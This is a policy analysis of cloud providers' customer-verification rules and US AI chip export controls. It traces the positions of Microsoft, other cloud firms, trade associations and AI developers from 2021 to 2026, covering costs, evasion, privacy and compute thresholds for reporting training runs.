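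By 2025 Smith was putting more emphasis on selling American AI abroad. That January, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips many of them could buy. According to Semafor (2025), the limits applied even to Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and Smith warned that China was using them to argue that countries could not rely on the United States. In Microsoft's February post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he asked the new administration to remove the quantity limits but keep the "qualitative security standards and AI use restrictions".

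Smith wanted to keep rules that resemble the Blueprint's conditions for a datacenter license, and to remove rules that would have limited Microsoft's sales. In May 2025, he told senators that the United States needed both innovation and diffusion, meaning wide adoption of the technology (Smith, 2025, *Winning the AI race*). Commerce said that month that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 as part of the remote-access rule.

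Microsoft has meanwhile accepted customer checks at some of its overseas datacenters. When it invested $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement to meet or exceed US standards in several areas. Microsoft said in November 2025 that these include cybersecurity, export controls and "Know Your Customer (KYC) best practices". It also said it had consulted the US and UAE governments and members of Congress while drafting the agreement, and had built a compliance system that draws on auditing standards. It did not say in its announcement which customers the companies check, what information they ask for or when they would turn someone away.

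These commitments probably helped Microsoft get export licenses. It said it had received licenses under President Biden partly because it worked to meet their security conditions, and had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. The politics were still unsettled, as Microsoft announced the new shipments despite Trump saying that Nvidia's most advanced chips would not leave the United States, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

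The 2026 remote-access rule gives Microsoft another reason to know who uses these chips. Microsoft would need a further license if Chinese companies together rented more capacity than the rule's threshold, at one site or across several linked sites. An A100 scores about 5,000 TPP, so 2,400 of them reach the threshold, which is about 3 percent of the capacity that the two sets of licenses allow in the UAE.

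Early news coverage does not appear to include a Microsoft position on the remote-access rule, though the company can still file a comment. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how operators must add up computing power across linked sites. Both matter to a company with as many datacenters as Microsoft. Smith's 2025 request to keep restrictions on the use of AI suggests that Microsoft might accept some control on remote access, though not necessarily this rule.

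### Did Microsoft retreat from its own proposal?

A critic could say that Microsoft supported customer checks only while they were vague. In 2023 Smith offered banking as the model and told senators that a datacenter license would include a know-your-customer requirement. Four months after that testimony, Commerce proposed a list of customer data to collect that was in some ways shorter than what banks collect, and Microsoft called some of the collection burdensome. Microsoft's KY3C proposal had also left out most of the details that determine how much the checks would cost.

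But Microsoft's objection to the Commerce rule resembled an argument it had made in 2021, long before KY3C. In 2023, its Blueprint limited the proposed checks to sensitive uses, which gave no reason to expect that Microsoft would support verifying the identity of every foreigner who rents a server. The G42 agreement, which Microsoft signed in the same month that it asked Commerce to collect less data, is further evidence that the company did not simply abandon customer checks when they became binding.

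So Microsoft did not oppose all identity checks, and the charge that it retreated on them seems weak. But self-interest would also explain this pattern. Collecting more data from every cloud customer would cost Microsoft money and might send some customers to foreign competitors, while checks at a few large datacenters in the UAE helped it win permission to export chips.

The charge is stronger on licensing. In 2023 Microsoft wanted licenses that would cover American developers training models in American datacenters. The safeguards it defended in 2025 were conditions on exporting chips, which would not affect the California laboratory in the earlier example. This policy is much narrower, even if Microsoft never formally withdrew the broader one.

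The best test would be Microsoft's view of the AI training reports in the 2024 proposal, because it had tentatively suggested something similar. Opposing the reports outright would still have been a real change of position, but asking for a clearer threshold would not. Friedman's summary of the 2024 filing mentions the data that providers would collect from customers, but not the training reports.

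## Where did other cloud companies and AI developers stand?

Cloud companies and their trade associations mostly opposed the identity checks in the 2024 proposed rule. Some of the associations were more open to reports on very large AI training runs, if Commerce set a clear threshold and asked only for facts a provider could know. Some AI developers have since begun checking their own users, which is separate from checking who rents a datacenter's chips.

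### What individual companies said

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models, and Microsoft endorsed the idea a week later. Google preferred that existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields, with guidance from a central standards body. This disagreement was about who should regulate AI models, and it left open whether cloud companies should have to verify their customers.

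Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, told Commerce in 2024 that the proposed rule would be ineffective and could harm national security by driving customers to foreign clouds or to less secure machines on their own premises (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). It also thought compliance would take resources away from better ways of stopping attackers. Akin noted that other commenters predicted law-abiding AI developers would go abroad to avoid the checks.

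The weight this deserves depends on how easily a customer can leave. Someone who rents one small server can switch providers in an afternoon, but a company that has built its software around Amazon's services would need much longer. A developer who needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has few providers to choose from.

In 2021, Google Cloud joined Microsoft in asking Commerce to walk back the plan. It is unclear whether Google or Oracle filed its own comment in 2024. Either could have done so without press coverage, so their apparent silence is not good evidence that they accepted the rule.

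### What the trade associations asked for

The software association BSA, whose members include IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, was fairly accommodating on AI. BSA (2024) wrote that customer checks "can play an important role" if the government aims them at the most capable models. It asked Commerce to write separate rules for AI and for hacking, because the AI reports were meant to track legitimate cloud use and the identity checks to catch misuse.

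BSA objected much more strongly to the requirements for ordinary accounts. It wanted providers to keep customer records for at most 90 days instead of two years, and to let customers use an account before verification was complete. It also wanted Commerce to drop the criminal penalties, which could reach $1 million and 20 years in prison. In 2021 BSA had doubted that identity checks would be worth their cost, according to Inside Cybersecurity, and its 2024 comment suggests it still doubted their value against hackers.

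The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, questioned whether Commerce had the legal power to issue the rule. The emergency-powers law behind the rule covers dealings that involve foreigners, and CCIA argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* that collecting Americans' data as well went beyond what Congress had authorized. CCIA also expected providers to withdraw some free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic, because they could not afford to verify every user.

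The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984 itself. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, said the Commerce Department should limit any identity checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempt close allies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), which mostly represents small and medium-sized companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal.

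The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024) based much of its case on cost. Commerce had estimated that a customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the i2Coalition cited a survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each KYC review. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) also used bank spending, and estimated a cost to the cloud industry of $2.5 billion a year. It calculated that US banks spent about 5.2 percent of their revenue on KYC in 2019, and applied that share to the cloud industry's $48.6 billion in revenue.

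Both comparisons probably overstate the cost, since the proposal mainly resembled the account-opening stage of banking KYC. The Chamber itself warned against comparing the two industries, because banks share international standards for verifying identity that cloud providers lack. Still, $39 looks low for a foreign company with several layers of owners.

NetChoice, whose members also include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed any "FDA for AI" and wanted the government to enforce existing laws instead. It says its views are not necessarily those of its members. Much of its comment attacked the government's dependence on Microsoft, citing the company's security failures. But NetChoice (2024) also thought cloud providers should report known or suspected malicious activity, a general duty that the rule did not contain.

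### Would attackers get around the checks?

Most of the associations predicted that serious attackers would lie. They could use stolen identities, prepaid cards or a third party who opens the account. The US-China Business Council added that state-backed hackers are the most likely to pass as Americans (USCBC (2024)), whom the proposal did not require providers to verify. Some attackers never open an account. CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that took over other people's routers and security cameras.

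Several commenters cited the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives. In September 2023 it concluded that the identity checks in Executive Order 13984 "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. This is an expert judgment, not a measurement, and it comes from an industry that would have to pay for the checks. The panel assessed a version that included national identification data. Commerce later left that data out, which probably made evasion easier.

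The i2Coalition complained that Commerce had no reliable data on which cloud services attackers use or how much harm the checks would prevent. This is a fair criticism, but CCIA also gave no figures for how much abuse the industry's preferred alternative stops. That alternative consisted of methods that leading providers already use, such as procedures for handling abuse reports.

Commerce replied mainly that other industries already have KYC rules, which help companies spot risks such as fraud, theft and the financing of terrorism (Bureau of Industry and Security). But a bank that accepts stolen identity documents can still catch the criminal by monitoring transactions, while a cloud provider that relied only on a customer identification program (CIP) would have fewer other ways to do so.

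The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that Commerce should make abuse deterrence programs (ADPs) the default instead of identity checks. It worried that identity checks would create a false sense of security, since an attacker who posed as an American would face less scrutiny. It also suggested that providers run ADPs jointly through a consortium, which providers in allied countries might join. If they did, that would partly address Amazon's concern about competition, because some of the foreign clouds that customers might move to would be running similar programs.

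ADPs can be too slow to stop an attack. The Chamber cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first machine they broke into, and two minutes in the fastest case. Monitoring that flags an account after an hour may be too late to protect the victim. But an identity check would have the same problem if customers could use their accounts while they waited for it, as BSA wanted.

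The evasion argument is much stronger for cheap servers than for large AI clusters. As Egan and Heim pointed out, a customer who wants thousands of linked chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. The customer also needs a plausible company and a lot of money. Even at that scale, intermediaries can hide the final user. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from datacenters in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If they are right, a supplier that verified Megaspeed's identity would still not have known where the chips would end up.

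### Would the checks endanger privacy?

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, supported the rule's goal but thought the checks would expose customers to new risks. Because foreigners can get driver's licenses, it expected that providers would tend to ask for passports as proof that customers were American, and that many would keep copies to show auditors they had checked. It was especially concerned about journalists and dissidents. It asked Commerce to specify what evidence would be acceptable and to require providers to destroy documents promptly after verifying that a customer was American.

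Foreign customers faced a greater risk because providers would have to keep their data for two years. The Global Network Initiative, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online, warned that governments would demand the stored data and that hackers would try to steal it (*GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, 2024). CCIA thought other governments might copy the rule and use it to identify their critics.

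Commerce had limited some of these risks, for instance by leaving the customer files with the provider. Destroying passport copies promptly would remove much of the remaining risk for Americans and would hinder investigators little. It is harder to decide how long to keep foreign customers' records. Deleting them after 90 days, as BSA wanted, would protect customers better, but a company that discovered a break-in six months later might find the attacker's records gone.

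The associations also expected the checks to damage trust in American companies, particularly in Europe. The Chamber noted that some European governments already wanted to keep their data away from American cloud providers because US agencies might access it. A rule that looked like a new form of surveillance would give those governments another argument for doing so.

The most serious legal objection concerned the AI training reports. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars cloud providers from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, except in a few cases such as emergencies. The proposal would have required providers to send Commerce many of the same records routinely. A regulation cannot override a statute, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, BSA, SIIA and the Chamber raised this conflict. The Center for Democracy & Technology found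 no such conflict in the CIP's record-keeping, because the provider keeps that data. The objection has mattered less since January 2025, when the AI reports lost their mandate.

### Can providers see what customers train?

SIIA told Commerce that a provider normally knows only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. But the proposed regulation, as BSA pointed out, asked for the estimated number of operations in a training run, its expected start and end dates, and information about the customer's training and cybersecurity practices, including any theft of the model. Many providers have contracts that forbid them to look at customers' data, so they could have obtained this information only by asking the customer.

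The proposal's broad definitions made this worse. A provider would have had to report dealings that "could result" in the training of a covered model, which SIIA thought might include almost any purchase of computing power. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that Commerce's list of dangerous capabilities included generating disinformation, which nearly any model that writes text can do. Commerce planned to publish narrow technical conditions that could have solved much of this, but commenters had to judge the proposal without them.

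These objections show that a provider cannot reliably judge what a model can do, but they do not rule out measuring computing power, and some of the associations offered to report on that basis. BSA suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, while admitting that this would catch some harmless work and miss smaller, powerful models.

The Chamber suggested the same number with two further conditions. The customer would have to use advanced chips that are subject to export controls, and would have to reach the threshold within a limited period, such as three months. With chips that perform 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of full speed, this would take:

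10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

The customer with 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, so under a three-month limit its provider would never have to report it. The Chamber wanted the time limit because a long-standing customer might otherwise cross the threshold through years of work unrelated to training. That concern is valid, but three months seems too short. A one-year limit would cover the 10,000-chip customer but would also produce more false alarms.

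BSA also wanted foreign customers to report themselves to the government. The provider would check only that a customer above the threshold had done so, which might avoid the conflict with the Stored Communications Act. A customer could still lie about what its model was for, but it could not easily hide a very large training run, since the provider would know how much computing power it had billed for.

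### What companies have said since 2025

Oracle opposed the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration published it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, called the plan "wildly overbroad". In Glueck (2025), *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, he argued that most AI chips in commercial clouds run ordinary business software and that nobody could secretly divert enough of them to matter. He also opposed holding commercial datacenters to security standards designed for sensitive government data. Microsoft, by contrast, asked the next administration to keep the rule's security standards.

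But Glueck accepted controls on developing frontier models outside the United States. For the largest datacenters, those with hundreds of thousands of chips, he wanted the government to understand "who controls them, and who the customers are". This is close to Egan and Heim's idea of checking only the biggest users.

The 2026 remote-access rule gives Oracle part of what it wanted. Glueck had complained that the Diffusion Rule applied everywhere instead of starting from a simple list of restricted countries. The 2026 rule uses the list he had in mind, but its threshold is far below the size of datacenter that worried him.

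The 2026 rule also weakens Amazon's argument about foreign competitors, because it covers foreign datacenters that use the controlled chips. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), American companies have an advantage in Malaysia and four other countries, where they can file monthly reports instead of getting the extra license for advanced chips.

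Early coverage of the rule does not appear to include positions from Amazon, Google, Oracle or the main AI developers. They can still comment, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies can raise concerns through their trade associations. Congress may also act, as the House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2026 that he opposed selling chips to China but did not oppose open models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026). Someone who opposes selling the chips might well want to restrict renting them too, but Amodei's stance on sales does not establish what Anthropic thinks of this rule.

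### Do AI developers check their own users?

Unlike a datacenter customer, someone who uses a model through an API doesn't control the chips it runs on. BSA read the 2024 proposal as excluding ready-made services such as model APIs, and asked Commerce to say so explicitly. Model developers have therefore done most of the checks on their users.

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that want to use some of its most advanced models through its API. Someone from the organization has to submit a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes it harder for a banned user to keep opening new accounts, but it does much less to establish who owns the organization.

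In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer its products, such as China. The ban applied wherever the customer operated. The 2024 proposal would only have required providers to identify such owners.

OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied advanced AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). Better identity checks would not have prevented these sales, because the companies knew who they were selling to. Checks on datacenter customers might not have revealed the sales either. The Singapore units used models rather than renting chips, so the datacenter's customer could have been OpenAI or Google itself.

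The US government has also taken an interest in who uses these models. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). To enforce such curbs, a developer has to tell foreign users from American ones. Cloud companies said in 2024 that doing this would be costly and that the checks would be easy to evade.

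Developers' checks also don't cover models that anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and made its weights public. K3 ranked above most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and a user whom either company turned away could run it instead. But running such a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, so a datacenter might be able to check customers whom no AI developer has checked.
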